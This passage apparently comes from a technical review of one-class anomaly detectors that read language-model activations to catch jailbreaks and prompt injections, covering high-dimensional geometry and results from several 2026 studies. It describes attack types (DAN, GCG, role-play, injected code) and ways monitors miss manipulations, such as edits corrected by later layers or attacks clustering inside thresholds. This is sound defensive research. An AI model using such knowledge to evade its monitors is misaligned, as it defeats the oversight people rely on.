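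A Gaussian kernel can't restore the difference. With γ set to 1/8,192, so that a typical pair has a similarity of 0.37, the new activation's similarity to each of the 10,000 stored examples is between about 0.34 and 0.40. A larger γ would widen the relative differences but push every similarity towards zero.

Beyer and colleagues also described two cases in which the problem does not arise. If all the coordinates rise and fall together, the points lie on a line and the extra dimensions have no effect. If the data form tight clusters and the query falls inside one, that cluster is clearly nearer than the rest. The second case is plausible for an assistant that handles code, recipes and poetry. But distances within the cluster become alike again, so the detector might easily separate recipes from code and still be poor at identifying which recipe request is strange.

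*On the Surprising Behavior of Distance Metrics in High Dimensional Space* (Aggarwal, Hinneburg and Keim, 2001) examined whether fractional distances would help. These raise each coordinate's difference to a power below 1 instead of squaring it, so a few large differences count for less. Fractional distances would therefore suit a monitor poorly if the manipulation consists of a few large differences. Chen and colleagues cite the paper as a reason to doubt that anomaly detection can work on activations, but then argue that activations have enough structure to make it feasible.

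### How little a hull encloses

High dimension is worst for the convex hull. Three points in a room span a triangle, which has no volume, so a random point in the room has no chance of landing exactly in it. In general, the hull of n points has at most n − 1 dimensions. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* identifies the critical point as where dimensions outnumber observations. With 1,000 benign examples in 4,096 dimensions, the hull has at most 999 dimensions and zero volume, so a new benign activation that varies in all directions has no chance of falling inside it.

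More examples give the hull some volume, and the centre of the distribution is the easiest place to enclose. In the 1960s the mathematician James Wendel calculated how many examples that takes. If n examples come independently from a distribution that is symmetric about its centre, with no special alignments, the hull contains the centre with probability

P = 1 − (1/2ⁿ⁻¹) Σ C(n − 1, i), summed over i from 0 to d − 1,

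where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from m. The centre lies outside the hull exactly when some plane through the centre has all the examples on one side. By symmetry, each example is as likely to be at x as at −x, so we can fix n lines through the centre and toss a coin to decide which end of each line holds the example. Of the 2ⁿ possible outcomes, the ones that leave all examples on one side correspond to the regions into which n planes through the centre cut the space. There are 2 Σ C(n − 1, i) such regions, and dividing by 2ⁿ gives the sum in the formula.

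*Another look at threshold phenomena for random cones* (2021) restates the result in terms of coins. P is the probability that n − 1 fair coin tosses produce at least d heads. When n = 2d, there are 2d − 1 tosses, so exactly one of heads or tails comes up at least d times, and P is one half. In 4,096 dimensions, 8,192 examples therefore have an even chance of enclosing the centre of the distribution. The probability changes abruptly around that number. With 7,800 examples the hull almost never contains the centre, and with 8,600 it almost always does.

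*Estimating the probability that a given vector is in the convex hull* (Hayakawa, Lyons and Oberhauser, 2021) cites a proof by Wagner and Welzl that, for any continuous distribution, no point has a higher chance of lying in the convex hull of a random sample than Wendel's formula gives. Most points have a far lower chance because they lie in the shell, not at the centre.

For any point, some plane through it cuts off the smallest share p of the distribution. If no example falls beyond that plane, the hull can't contain the point. The chance that at least one of N examples falls there is at most Np, so the hull needs at least 1/(2p) examples to have an even chance of containing the point. Hayakawa and colleagues prove that (3d + 1)/p examples, rounded up, are always enough for an even chance in d dimensions.

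For a Gaussian point at the typical distance √d from the mean, p is the probability that a single standard normal variable exceeds √d. In 20 dimensions p is about 0.0000039, so a 50% chance of enclosing the point takes between 130,000 and 16 million examples. In 4,096 dimensions it takes more than 10⁸⁹⁰, which is too many prompts to collect.

Bonnet, Chasapis and colleagues (2018) give the corresponding result for the whole distribution in *Threshold phenomena for high-dimensional random polytopes*. As d grows, the hull of N Gaussian examples contains a vanishing share of the distribution if N stays below roughly e^(d/2), and nearly all of it if N stays above that. For points spread evenly through a ball, the threshold is higher, roughly d^((d+1)/2), because nearly all of the ball's volume is near its surface.

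*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) gives a smaller threshold for the ball, 2^(d/2)/d examples for a new point to fall inside the hull, and attributes it to Bárány and Füredi (1988). But that figure is how many points one can draw before some of them fall inside the hull of the others. The correct threshold also grows at least exponentially with d, so the mistake doesn't affect the paper's main conclusion.

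Balestriero and colleagues measured how quickly this problem arises in image features from a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large image collection. They randomly chose 10, 20 or 30 of the network's 512 features. The hull of about a million training images contained 90% of the test images with 10 features, 26% with 20 and 1% with 30.

Activations may occupy a low-dimensional surface inside the larger space, but Balestriero and colleagues found with synthetic data that this reduces the number of examples needed only if the surface is flat. Data from a four-dimensional flat subspace needed no more examples than ordinary four-dimensional data, however many dimensions the full space had. Data on a one-dimensional curve that bent through many dimensions needed as many examples as data that filled those dimensions, because the hull has to span every direction in which the curve bends.

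Careful selection of the benign examples can't make the hull fill much of the space either. Vershynin proves that a polytope with N corners inside an n-dimensional ball fills at most a fraction (3√(ln N / n))ⁿ of the ball, wherever the corners are. Chen and colleagues had 206,000 safe examples. With that many corners in 4,096 dimensions, the fraction is below 10⁻³²⁰⁰.

A detector that flags everything outside the hull would therefore flag practically every new benign input. Scoring activations by their distance from the hull avoids this, but that score depends little on the hull's shape. In the whitened Gaussian case with 206,000 examples, a new benign activation is about 61 from the nearest point of the hull and 64 from the mean. The hull is so small compared with the shell that the two distances measure nearly the same thing, so distance from the hull also dilutes shifts along a single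 direction.

### Estimating the spread

So far we have assumed the designer knows the true covariance. In practice, the designer has to estimate it from examples, and an estimate from n examples has non-zero variance in at most n − 1 directions. With 1,000 examples in 4,096 dimensions, the estimate has zero variance in at least 3,097 directions. The matrix then has no inverse, so the Mahalanobis distance is undefined.

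The distance can be computed when there are more examples than dimensions, but it can still be inaccurate. By chance, the sample varies less in some directions than the full distribution does, and inverting the covariance matrix gives those directions too much weight. New examples therefore seem more unusual than they are. With 8,192 Gaussian examples in 4,096 dimensions, the squared distance averages about 4,096 for the training examples and about 8,200 for new benign ones.

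Even with 206,000 examples, the average for new benign activations is about 4,179, or 2% too high. The shell is so thin that a threshold that flags 5% of the training examples flags about 24% of new benign ones. Setting the threshold on held-out examples corrects the false alarm rate but not the misplaced weights.

The standard remedy is shrinkage, which mixes the estimated covariance S with a simple matrix that has the same variance in every direction:

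S_shrunk = (1 − β)S + βvI.

Here v is the average variance, I is the identity matrix and β is a number between 0 and 1. Shrinkage raises the smallest variances and lowers the largest, so the matrix always has an inverse. Adding a small constant to the diagonal, as Chen and colleagues do, has the same effect apart from an overall rescaling. The best β depends on the number of examples, because S is less reliable when there are fewer of them.

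Shrinkage doesn't supply the missing information. In the example with 1,000 activations, suppose the true variance is 1 in every direction and β is 0.1. Shrinkage then assigns a variance of 0.1 to the 3,097 directions with no observed variance. Each of these directions adds nothing to the scores of the training examples but about 10 to the score of a new benign activation, for a total of about 31,000. A threshold based on the training scores would reject every new input.

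Splitting the data into clusters makes the shortage worse, because 206,000 examples divided among 200 clusters leaves only about 1,000 per cluster. Chen and colleagues warn that covariance estimates become ill-conditioned when clusters are this small relative to the dimension, so small errors in the matrix cause large errors in its inverse.

### What real activations add

Real activations don't vary equally in all directions, and before whitening this makes the space effectively smaller. Spokoiny (2023), in *Concentration of the squared norm of a high dimensional sub-gaussian vector*, gives the rule for a Gaussian vector with mean zero and covariance B. Its squared length concentrates around tr(B), the sum of the variances, and the typical deviation depends mainly on tr(B²), the sum of their squares. The relative spread is the same as for r directions of equal variance, where

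r = tr(B)² / tr(B²).

This r is a common measure of effective dimension, and it equals d when all variances are equal. Beyer and colleagues showed that distances lose their contrast as the number of dimensions grows without limit, even if the variance of the i-th direction is only 1/i. But the loss is slow. With those variances, r is only about 48 at 4,096 dimensions.

Full whitening removes this advantage because it rescales every direction to the same variance. Suppose 20 directions have a variance of 10 and the other 4,076 have a variance of 0.001. The effective dimension is about 21 before whitening and 4,096 after it. If the designer adds a constant of 1 to every variance before inverting, the 20 high-variance directions keep 91% of their weight and the rest keep 0.1%. A shift of five standard deviations along a high-variance direction then triggers the alarm 88% of the time, compared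 with 9% under full whitening.

Adding the constant also makes the detector miss shifts along the minor directions. A shift of one unit along one of them is 32 standard deviations, which full whitening would catch almost every time. With the constant added, the same shift raises the score by only about 1, too little to be detected. Although the constant is numerically convenient, it also determines which manipulations the detector can catch, and we can't tell from the benign data whether its value is right for that purpose.

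Both calculations treat the benign region as an ellipsoid, and there is now direct evidence that this description is incomplete. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) compares activations from natural text with synthetic ones. In the hardest comparison, the synthetic activations are random vectors drawn from a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as the activations from natural text, so both groups have the same average squared Mahalanobis distance.

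The models nevertheless processed natural and synthetic activations differently. Finlayson and colleagues passed each activation through a layer and divided its length after the layer by its length before. Natural activations generally grew a little, while synthetic ones shrank at many layers. A threshold on this ratio alone separated natural from Gaussian activations with an AUROC of 0.983 at the best of the tested layers of Llama 3.1 8B, 0.997 for OLMo 3 7B and 0.965 for Qwen 3 8B. These best-layer results are optimistic, since the test used only 128 activations of each kind and the AUROC fell to 0.555 at a late layer of Llama and 0.478 at the last layer tested in Qwen.

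They also followed curved paths from one activation to another and measured how fast the layers' output changed along the way. Between two natural activations, the output usually changed rapidly along one stretch of the path. They interpret this stretch as a barrier between two basins, which are regions that the layers pull nearby activations towards. Pairs of synthetic activations mostly shared a basin. If this interpretation is right, the benign region consists of many neighbouring basins, and an ellipsoid around all of them includes much space where ordinary text never produces activations.

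That doesn't mean the growth ratio can detect manipulation. A jailbreak is real text, and the model's own processing produces the resulting activations, unlike the randomly generated synthetic ones. Direct edits are closer to the synthetic case, but the layers partly correct them. Over successive layers, the growth of synthetic activations approached that of natural ones, so a monitor that reads a late layer may find little trace of an earlier edit.

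An edit can also move an activation into a region that natural activations already occupy. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, Finlayson and colleagues found one basin for refusals and another for compliant answers. They asked the model why the sky is blue and moved the activation of only the first response token into the refusal basin. The model refused to answer, and the activations of the following tokens were in the same region as those of ordinary refusals.

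## Does a boundary around a single activation vector catch unseen attacks?

The calculations above suggest that a boundary in thousands of dimensions should miss most manipulations that act along only a few directions. Chen and colleagues got better results than these calculations predict in a large test on six language models, but none of their one-class methods came close to a probe trained on unsafe examples.

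### How the test worked

The models ranged from Qwen2 (1.5 billion parameters) to Gemma 4 (26 billion). For each input, the detectors used one activation, taken at the last token of the model's response.

Some of the roughly 206,000 safe examples per model came from collections of maths problems, programming tasks, exam questions and general instructions. The rest came from the harmless parts of three safety benchmarks, whose harmful parts supplied about 314,000 unsafe test examples per model. The benchmarks were BeaverTails, which contains requests for harmful content; ToxiGen, which contains toxic and hateful statements; and HarmBench, which contains harmful requests and methods for getting a model to comply. Chen and colleagues used eight of these methods, including jailbreaks written by people and strings of odd characters optimized against each model. One of the eight, DirectRequest,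 makes the harmful request without any attack.

When a model correctly refused a HarmBench attack, its activation went into the safe set. This is reasonable for a monitor that reads the end of the response, since a refused attack has done no damage. But it means the attack methods were not entirely unseen, because the detectors were fitted to some failed attacks and then tested on whether they flagged successful ones.

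The harmless test examples also came from the same sources as the training examples, so the false alarm rates were measured on familiar kinds of input. On two harmless datasets left out of training, one of the new detectors flagged between 12% and 92% of examples, depending on the model.

### What the detectors caught

Chen and colleagues compared five established one-class methods with two of their own, FreqMask-KM and LearnedMask-LoRA, and with a supervised probe. The table shows their results averaged over the five models with at least 8 billion parameters. The last column gives the lowest and highest detection rates among those models.

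| Method | AUROC | Detection rate at 5% false alarms | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised probe | 0.99 | 94% | 91–96% |
| LearnedMask-LoRA | 0.91 | 62% | 45–72% |
| FreqMask-KM | 0.90 | 47% | 26–68% |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.90 | 61% | 38–73% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.89 | 48% | 41–64% |
| One-class SVM | 0.86 | 44% | 19–69% |
| CVDD | 0.69 | 38% | 35–43% |
| Deep SVDD | 0.49 | 6% | 2–12% |

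On each of these five models, the best one-class method had an AUROC between 0.90 and 0.94. The best method was FreqMask-KM on Ministral 8B and Llama 3 8B, the Gaussian mixture on Qwen3 8B and GPT-oss 20B, and LearnedMask-LoRA on Gemma 4 26B. On the small Qwen2 model, no one-class method exceeded 0.80, which Chen and colleagues attribute to its poorer representations.

At a 5% false-alarm rate, the best one-class method caught between 36% of unsafe cases (on Qwen2) and 73% (on GPT-oss), while the probe caught between 88% and 96%. The one-class method missed five to nine times as many cases as the probe, depending on the model. The comparison favours the probe, which had trained on labelled unsafe examples and so did not have to detect unfamiliar attacks, as one-class methods are supposed to do. Still, a developer who chooses a one-class method to cover unknown attacks will catch far fewer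 of the known ones than with a probe.

The ranking of the methods also depended on the measure and the model. The Gaussian mixture matched FreqMask-KM in average AUROC but caught considerably more unsafe cases. The one-class SVM had the highest detection rate of any one-class method on Ministral, at 69%, but its rate on Llama was only 19%. A developer with only benign data couldn't have known which method to choose for which model.

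Deep SVDD performed below chance on three of the six models, and its AUROC varied widely across random seeds, with a standard deviation of up to 0.18.

### Local sparsity

Chen and colleagues attribute the better results to a property they call local sparsity. They start from the linear representation hypothesis, that each activation is a sum of a few concept directions out of a very large number. A sparse autoencoder approximately recovers those concepts as features. On Llama, an average activation uses about 66 of the 16,384 features. Local sparsity means that similar inputs use largely the same few features. Two recipe requests, for instance, might both use features for food and quantities and leave thousands of others at zero. If so, a detector that compares a recipe request with other recipe requests works in far fewer dimensions.

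FreqMask-KM is the detector described earlier that combines a sparse autoencoder with clusters. It uses all the autoencoder's features to find the nearest cluster centre, but only the most frequently active ones to compute the score. Chen and colleagues call this selection a mask and use the same one for the whole safe set. The mask keeps from 25 features on Gemma to 400 on Llama and Qwen3.

Suppose there are only six features, for food, quantities, code, politeness, insults and law. The recipe cluster has its centre at (6, 4, 0, 2, 0, 0) and the programming cluster at (0, 1, 7, 2, 0, 0). Insults and law are rare in the safe data, so the mask keeps only the other four features. An ordinary recipe request at (7, 3, 0, 1, 0, 0) scores 1 + 1 + 0 + 1 = 3. A strange request at (5, 4, 0, 9, 3, 0) is also nearest to the recipe centre and scores 1 + 0 + 0 + 7 = 8, almost entirely because its politeness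 value is extreme. Without the mask, the insults feature would have added 3 and raised the score to 11.

LearnedMask-LoRA starts from the same kind of clusters but learns a separate mask for each one. The mask selects a small set of features from which the autoencoder can still reconstruct the cluster's safe activations. On most models, the method then makes small adjustments to the autoencoder for that cluster. The score is the error in reconstructing an activation from the selected features, which should be small if the activation resembles the cluster and large otherwise.

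To check whether safe activations are this simple, Chen and colleagues counted the directions needed to account for 90% of the variance. Across all the safe data, there were 72 for Llama, 43 for Qwen3 and 78 for GPT-oss. Within single clusters, using only each cluster's most frequent features, the medians fell to 22, 20 and 17.5. The medians for Qwen2 and Ministral were somewhat higher, at 36 and 40.5. In the Gaussian calculation above, cutting the dimension from 100 to 20 raised the detection rate for a shift of three standard deviations from 16% to 36%, so a reduction of this size could improve detection considerably. But the count leaves out the directions that hold the remaining 10% of the variance, and an attack may act along one of those.

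### How much of the result does local sparsity explain?

One comparison supports the explanation. CVDD, which is related to Deep SVDD but uses several centres, averaged an AUROC of 0.69 on the five larger models. Replacing its learned map with the sparse autoencoder raised this to 0.81, and FreqMask-KM, which adds a mask and uses a slightly different distance, reached 0.90.

But a Gaussian mixture fitted directly to the activations, without an autoencoder or a mask, also reached 0.90, and the plain Mahalanobis distance reached 0.89. Chen and colleagues respond that any successful method must exploit local sparsity, either by design or implicitly. This claim is hard to test because any other method's success would count as support for it.

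Their own variations also gave mixed results. Giving FreqMask-KM a separate mask of frequent features for each cluster, which should suit local structure better than a single shared mask, lowered the average AUROC from 0.90 to 0.79. Removing the mask altogether lowered AUROC by 0.12 on GPT-oss and 0.09 on Gemma but made almost no difference on the other four models. The results show that activations have enough structure to make one-class detection feasible, but not that a detector has to use that structure cluster by cluster.

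Chen and colleagues also examined how unsafe examples differ from safe ones in the same cluster. For each group, they listed the kept features that were active in more than half of the examples, then divided the number of features on both lists by the number on at least one. The median ratio was at least 0.94 on every model, so unsafe inputs mostly used the same common features as safe inputs, at different strengths. The comparison leaves out the rare features that the mask removes.

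A bigger problem for anyone without attack data is that small changes in the settings can ruin the detector. On Ministral, FreqMask-KM had an AUROC of 0.914 with 50 clusters but 0.77 with 25 or 100, and Chen and colleagues have no explanation for the drop. On Qwen3, a mask of 200 features gave 0.915, while a mask of 50 gave 0.378, well below chance. LearnedMask-LoRA's adjustments to the autoencoder improved four models but lowered GPT-oss from 0.919 to 0.818, so Chen and colleagues left them out of the main results for GPT-oss. The team had unsafe examples to help choose these settings, but a developer without any could easily choose a bad combination.

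The layer matters just as much. On the HarmBench attacks alone, FreqMask-KM had an AUROC of 0.956 at layer 25 of Llama, 0.799 at layer 24 and 0.785 at layer 28. Chen and colleagues chose the layer by a rule of thumb instead of tuning it. On Llama and GPT-oss, the rule happened to lead them to the best layer they later tried. On Gemma, it gave a layer with an AUROC of 0.828, when layer 12 would have given 0.963. Detectors that follow an input through many layers don't require choosing a single one.

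### What the theorem bounds

Chen and colleagues also prove a theorem about how much safe data FreqMask-KM needs. It compares the detector fitted to n safe examples with an ideal version fitted to unlimited safe data, both using the same threshold. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chance that the two disagree about a new safe input is at most

η + L·ε, where ε = ρ + √(2s/(nπ)) · (v + B√(2 ln(4K/δ))).

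The symbols have the following meanings:

- η is the chance that the fitted detector puts a new safe input in a different cluster from the ideal one.
- L measures how densely safe scores crowd around the threshold.
- ρ is the error in the cluster centres that comes from grouping the training examples differently from the ideal detector.
- s is the largest number of kept features that vary within any one cluster.
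- π is the share of the safe data in the smallest cluster, and K is the number of clusters.
- v and B are limits on the typical and the largest distance of a safe example from its centre, measured on the kept features.

The total number of features, 16,384, doesn't appear in the bound. It enters only through a condition for choosing the right mask,

n ≥ (8/γ²) · ln(4 × 16,384/δ),

where γ is the gap in frequency between the last feature the mask keeps and the first one it drops. The logarithm is what makes the result encouraging, because doubling the number of features raises the required n by only about 5%.

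The gap requirement is harder to meet. Fitting on four fifths of the safe data leaves about 165,000 examples, and with δ = 0.05 the gap must then be at least 2.6 percentage points. Llama's mask keeps 400 features. Frequencies lie between 0 and 100%, so the average gap between neighbours among the top 401 is at most 0.25 points. A gap of 2.6 points at the cut-off would therefore be surprising, and a gap of 0.1 points would require more than 100 million examples. The detector may still work, since confusing two features of nearly equal frequency might do little harm, but the theorem probably doesn't cover it. The theorem also assumes that the autoencoder was trained on separate data, but the experiments used the same pool to train the autoencoder and fit the detector. It takes the clustering errors η and ρ as given instead of showing that they are small.

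Even when all its conditions hold, the theorem only bounds how far the fitted detector is from its ideal version, which might itself miss every attack. Chen and colleagues state that whether safe and unsafe inputs can be separated also depends on what the unsafe inputs look like, so local sparsity alone can't determine it.

The paper illustrates the point with an artificial example. One feature separates safe from unsafe inputs perfectly, while D other features switch on weakly and at random, equally often in both groups. A mask that keeps only the informative feature gives an AUROC of 1. Without the mask, the random features add noise, and the AUROC falls towards 0.5 as D grows, reaching about 0.65 when D is 16,384. But the mask finds the informative feature only because that feature is active in every safe input. If unsafe inputs differed in a rare feature instead, the same mask would remove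 the only feature that distinguishes them.

### Harmful content and manipulation

Two of the three test categories, BeaverTails and ToxiGen, consist of harmful content, and nobody has tampered with the model or tricked it. An average over the three categories therefore mostly measures how well a detector identifies harmful content.

Detecting such content doesn't require the model's activations. Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, fitted one-class methods to text embeddings, which are vectors that a separate model computes to represent a text's meaning. With 10,000 safe texts and 2,000 toxic ones, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.944, compared with 0.733 for the Euclidean distance. Activations should have an advantage in detecting manipulations that a reader of the text would miss, such as a backdoor triggered by a common first name. Neither BeaverTails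 nor ToxiGen contains such manipulations.

The HarmBench results are more relevant. FreqMask-KM's AUROC on that category was 0.956 on Llama and 0.966 on GPT-oss, higher than its three-category averages on the same models. This is fairly good evidence that one activation can distinguish successful jailbreaks from safe exchanges. But the detector uses an activation from the end of the response, so it may be detecting a harmful answer rather than the attack that produced it. A detector of harmful answers would be useful, but it wouldn't flag a prompt injection that makes an assistant end its summary with a limerick. Pooling the eight attack methods could also hide a weakness, because a detector might catch jailbreaks that use strings of odd characters and miss those written in ordinary prose.

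Feng and colleagues tested whether adding a one-class score improves a guard model, a language model trained to judge whether a conversation is safe. They combined the guard's verdict with the Mahalanobis distance of the guard's own activations and with perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. On average, the combination caught 7 percentage points more of the bad behaviour than the guard alone. The Mahalanobis distance helped most on test sets whose activations lay far from the line between familiar safe and familiar unsafe examples. On some test sets, including insecure code and deception in calls to outside software, every method caught less than 20% of the cases.

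### When attacks look more uniform than normal prompts

All the detectors above, apart from the probe, assume that unsafe activations are farther from some benign reference than benign ones are. An experiment on much smaller models shows how this assumption can fail. *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) presents LatentBiopsy, a detector fitted to only 200 safe prompts. It reads the activation at the prompt's last token and finds the direction along which the safe activations vary most. It then measures the angle between each prompt's activation and that direction. The score depends on how many standard deviations the angle is from the safe average, whether above or below.

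Llorente-Saguer tested LatentBiopsy on two Qwen models with 0.5 and 0.8 billion parameters, each in three versions: the base model, the model trained to follow instructions, and that trained model altered so it could no longer refuse. The harmful prompts were 520 plainly worded requests from AdvBench. LatentBiopsy separated them from ordinary prompts with an AUROC between 0.937 and 0.964, and removing the ability to refuse changed the AUROC by at most 0.005.

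Within each model, the harmful prompts had very similar angles. In the larger instruction-trained model, ordinary prompts averaged 67° with a standard deviation of 15°, while harmful ones averaged 103° with a standard deviation of less than 2°. In the smaller one, ordinary prompts averaged 101° and harmful ones 75°, with a spread of only 2° for the harmful prompts. A detector that flagged only large angles would work on the larger model but fail almost completely on the smaller one, where nearly every harmful prompt would look more normal than the ordinary prompts. LatentBiopsy avoids this problem by flagging both unusually large and unusually small angles.

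Distance from a cluster centre can be misleading in the same way. Chen and colleagues found some clusters in every model they tested where unsafe examples were closer to the centre than safe ones. FreqMask-KM has only an upper threshold, so it can't flag an activation for being too close to the centre.

When attacks cluster tightly, a small change in the threshold can also change the detection rate sharply, because most of the attacks cross it together. The precision figures for LatentBiopsy imply that catching 90% of the harmful prompts meant flagging between 7% and 13% of the ordinary ones. Limiting false alarms to 5% would have put the threshold inside the harmful cluster and missed more of the harmful prompts.

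The tightness may have little to do with harm. Llorente-Saguer suggests that AdvBench prompts follow such a narrow template that their last-token activations are nearly identical. A follow-up, *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026), reports that punctuation alone nearly separates AdvBench prompts from the ordinary ones, because every AdvBench prompt ends with a full stop and most of the ordinary prompts don't. A detector that reads the last token may therefore have been detecting the full stop.

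In the follow-up, Llorente-Saguer stripped the final punctuation, added harmful and harmless prompts from other sources, and took each coordinate's maximum over all tokens instead of its value at the last token. The scores that used no harmful examples, including the angle from the benign mean, stayed below an AUROC of 0.78 on all 12 small models. At a 1% false-alarm rate, they caught less than 5% of the harmful prompts. The drop can't be attributed to punctuation alone, because the other changes were made at the same time and the scores were not identical to LatentBiopsy's.

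The activations did contain the information needed to distinguish harmful prompts from benign ones. A single direction fitted to 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts had an average AUROC of 0.982 and caught about 80% of harmful prompts at a 1% false-alarm rate. A simpler version of that direction, the difference between the harmful and benign means, was nearly perpendicular (about 82°) to the direction in which benign activations varied most. The main direction of benign variation therefore gave almost no indication of which direction separates harmful prompts from benign ones.

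## Does watching several layers or many inputs work better?

A detector that reads one activation from one input can depend on the choice of layer for its success, as Chen and colleagues' FreqMask-KM did. A detector that follows an input through every layer avoids this choice. One that pools many inputs can detect shifts too weak to show in any single input. Both need a new definition of normal, the first based on how activations change from layer to layer and the second on how a batch of activations is distributed.

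### Ranking neighbours at every layer

Zhang and colleagues' detector, Manifold Trajectory Kinetics (MTK), compares each new prompt with the stored bank of 800 benign and 800 openly malicious prompts. At every layer, MTK sorts the 1,600 stored prompts by the Euclidean distance between their last-token activations and the new prompt's, then records the average rank of the ten nearest benign prompts. A 32-layer model gives 32 numbers per prompt. An isolation forest trained only on the rank sequences of benign prompts then scores how unusual the new sequence is.

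For example, a bank might hold four benign prompts (B) and four malicious ones (M), with MTK averaging the ranks of the two nearest benign prompts instead of ten. If an ordinary request's neighbours at some layer are, from nearest to farthest, B, B, M, B, M, M, B, M, the two nearest benign prompts rank 1 and 2, so MTK's value is 1.5. For a jailbreak with the order M, M, B, M, B, B, M, B, the ranks are 3 and 5, so the value is 4. A few layers later, the jailbreak's order might begin B, M, B, which lowers the value to 2.

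With one attack, the jailbreaks most resembled malicious prompts around layers 16 to 20 and became more like benign ones after about layer 22. Zhang and colleagues expect this kind of shift because a jailbreak wraps a malicious request in text that gets the model to comply.

Ranks preserve only the order of the neighbours. If a manipulation moved an activation far from the whole bank without changing that order, MTK would produce the same ranks. MTK detects resemblance to malicious requests, so it might well miss a prompt injection that asks only for something harmless, such as a limerick.

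MTK also needs the malicious half of its bank, so it isn't purely a one-class method. If the bank held only benign prompts, the ten nearest would always have ranks 1 to 10, and every input would score 5.5 at every layer.

### How well MTK ranks jailbreaks

Zhang and colleagues tested MTK on four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and ten jailbreak methods, including persuasion, translation into Zulu and GCG, which appends an optimized string of odd characters. For each method, they mixed 500 attacks with 500 benign prompts. MTK's AUROC averaged 0.940 over the 40 combinations of model and method, ranging from 0.835 to 0.990.

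MTK was more consistent than all seven rival detectors. A classifier that reads the last layer had an AUROC of 0.976 against one attack on Vicuna but 0.002 against the same attack on Llama 3, where it ranked almost every jailbreak as safer than almost every benign prompt. MTK scored 0.835 and 0.938 in those two cases. It also did better than most rivals on harmless prompts with alarming words and against attackers who know the detector.

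MTK caught 93% of GCG attacks at a 5% false alarm rate, 74% at 1% and 19% at 0.1%. If 10 of 10,000 requests are attacks, the 1% setting catches about 7 of them and raises about 100 false alarms. The result at 0.1% is very rough, because 0.1% of 500 benign prompts is half a prompt.

The choice of one-class method for drawing the final boundary still matters. Zhang and colleagues tested two alternatives to the isolation forest on three of the attacks on Llama 2. The average AUROC was 0.938 with the forest, 0.878 with a one-class SVM and 0.814 with a detector based on principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the main directions of benign variation. They regard all three results as strong, but the gap between the forest and the PCA detector is as large as many of the gaps between rival methods in the previous section.

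The average AUROC also varied with the size of the bank. It was 0.838 with 200 prompts of each kind, 0.938 with 800, 0.912 with 1,200 and 0.906 with 1,600. The headline results use 800, the size with the highest average of the four.

Some of Zhang and colleagues' test prompts may have leaked into the bank, although they write that the two come from different datasets. Their detailed settings list 100 AdvBench requests among the 800 malicious prompts, and they also built the test jailbreaks from AdvBench. AdvBench has 520 requests, so unless they excluded the overlap, about a fifth of the jailbreaks could be disguised versions of requests already in the bank.

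The overlap probably doesn't explain the result. When Zhang and colleagues built the malicious half from a single source, AdvBench gave AUROCs between 0.879 and 0.894, depending on the benign source. SafeRLHF, a different collection of harmful requests, gave AUROCs between 0.818 and 0.929. MTK can therefore work without AdvBench prompts, though a poor pairing of malicious and benign sources can lower its AUROC considerably.

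### Measuring the steps between layers

A detector that uses many layers can also be fitted without malicious prompts. In *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pham and Sun (2026) fitted their detector, LCF, to 200 clean examples per model. They reasoned that a model's activations normally change smoothly from one layer to the next, and that a manipulation has to redirect the computation somewhere, which should produce an unusual jump.

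For the last token of the prompt, LCF computes the difference between the activations at neighbouring layers,

δₗ = aₗ₊₁ − aₗ,

and scores each difference by

sₗ = √( Σⱼ ((δₗⱼ − μₗⱼ) / σₗⱼ)² ),

where μₗⱼ and σₗⱼ are the mean and standard deviation of coordinate j in the clean examples. This is a Mahalanobis distance that ignores correlations between coordinates. LCF then standardizes the score of each layer, collects the results in a vector z with one entry per layer, and computes a second Mahalanobis distance,

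D = √((z − z̄)ᵀ P (z − z̄)).

Here z̄ is the average vector for clean examples and P is the inverse covariance of the layer scores, which LCF estimates with shrinkage.

LCF needs only a mean and a standard deviation for each coordinate, plus a covariance matrix with 28 to 48 rows, depending on the number of layers, rather than a full covariance matrix for thousands of coordinates. As a result, it can't detect when two coordinates have ordinary values in an unusual combination. D also rises when the layer scores are unusually low, so LCF can flag inputs that a detector with only an upper threshold on each layer would accept.

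Min and colleagues expect the combined distance to catch changes spread thinly over many layers. Whether it does depends on how correlated the layer scores are. Suppose the scores follow a Gaussian distribution and a manipulation raises all 32 of them by one standard deviation. At 5% false alarms, a monitor on one layer flags the manipulation 26% of the time. The combined distance flags it 91% of the time if the scores are independent, but only 7% of the time if every pair has a correlation of 0.9, because benign inputs then also often raise all the scores together.

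### What LCF caught

The table shows the share of inputs that LCF flagged in unmodified models. DAN prompts tell the model to act as an AI without rules. The plain harmful requests contain no jailbreak.

| Input | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAN jailbreaks | 92% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GCG jailbreaks | 66% | 85% | 99% | 99% |
| Role-play jailbreaks | 62% | 100% | 94% | 100% |
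| Plain harmful requests | 27% | 65% | 61% | 92% |
| False alarms, jailbreak test | 13% | 17% | 17% | 22% |
| Injected text | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Injected code in emails | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Injected code in coding questions | 43% | 88% | 91% | 100% |
| False alarms, injection test | 15–17% | 13–14% | 14% | 15–19% |

These detection rates look much higher than those of the single-activation methods, but LCF's false alarm rates were between 13% and 22%, well above the 5% limit used for those methods. On Qwen2.5 14B, LCF flagged plain harmful requests almost as often as jailbreaks, so the subject of the request, rather than the jailbreak, may have triggered many of its detections there.

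On Llama 3, by contrast, LCF separated plain harmful requests from clean ones with an AUROC of only 0.647. A supervised detector that measures how disabling layers and replacing tokens affect the model reached 0.986. It needs labelled attacks and 65 to 113 extra passes through the model per prompt, whereas LCF adds less than 0.1% to the running time.

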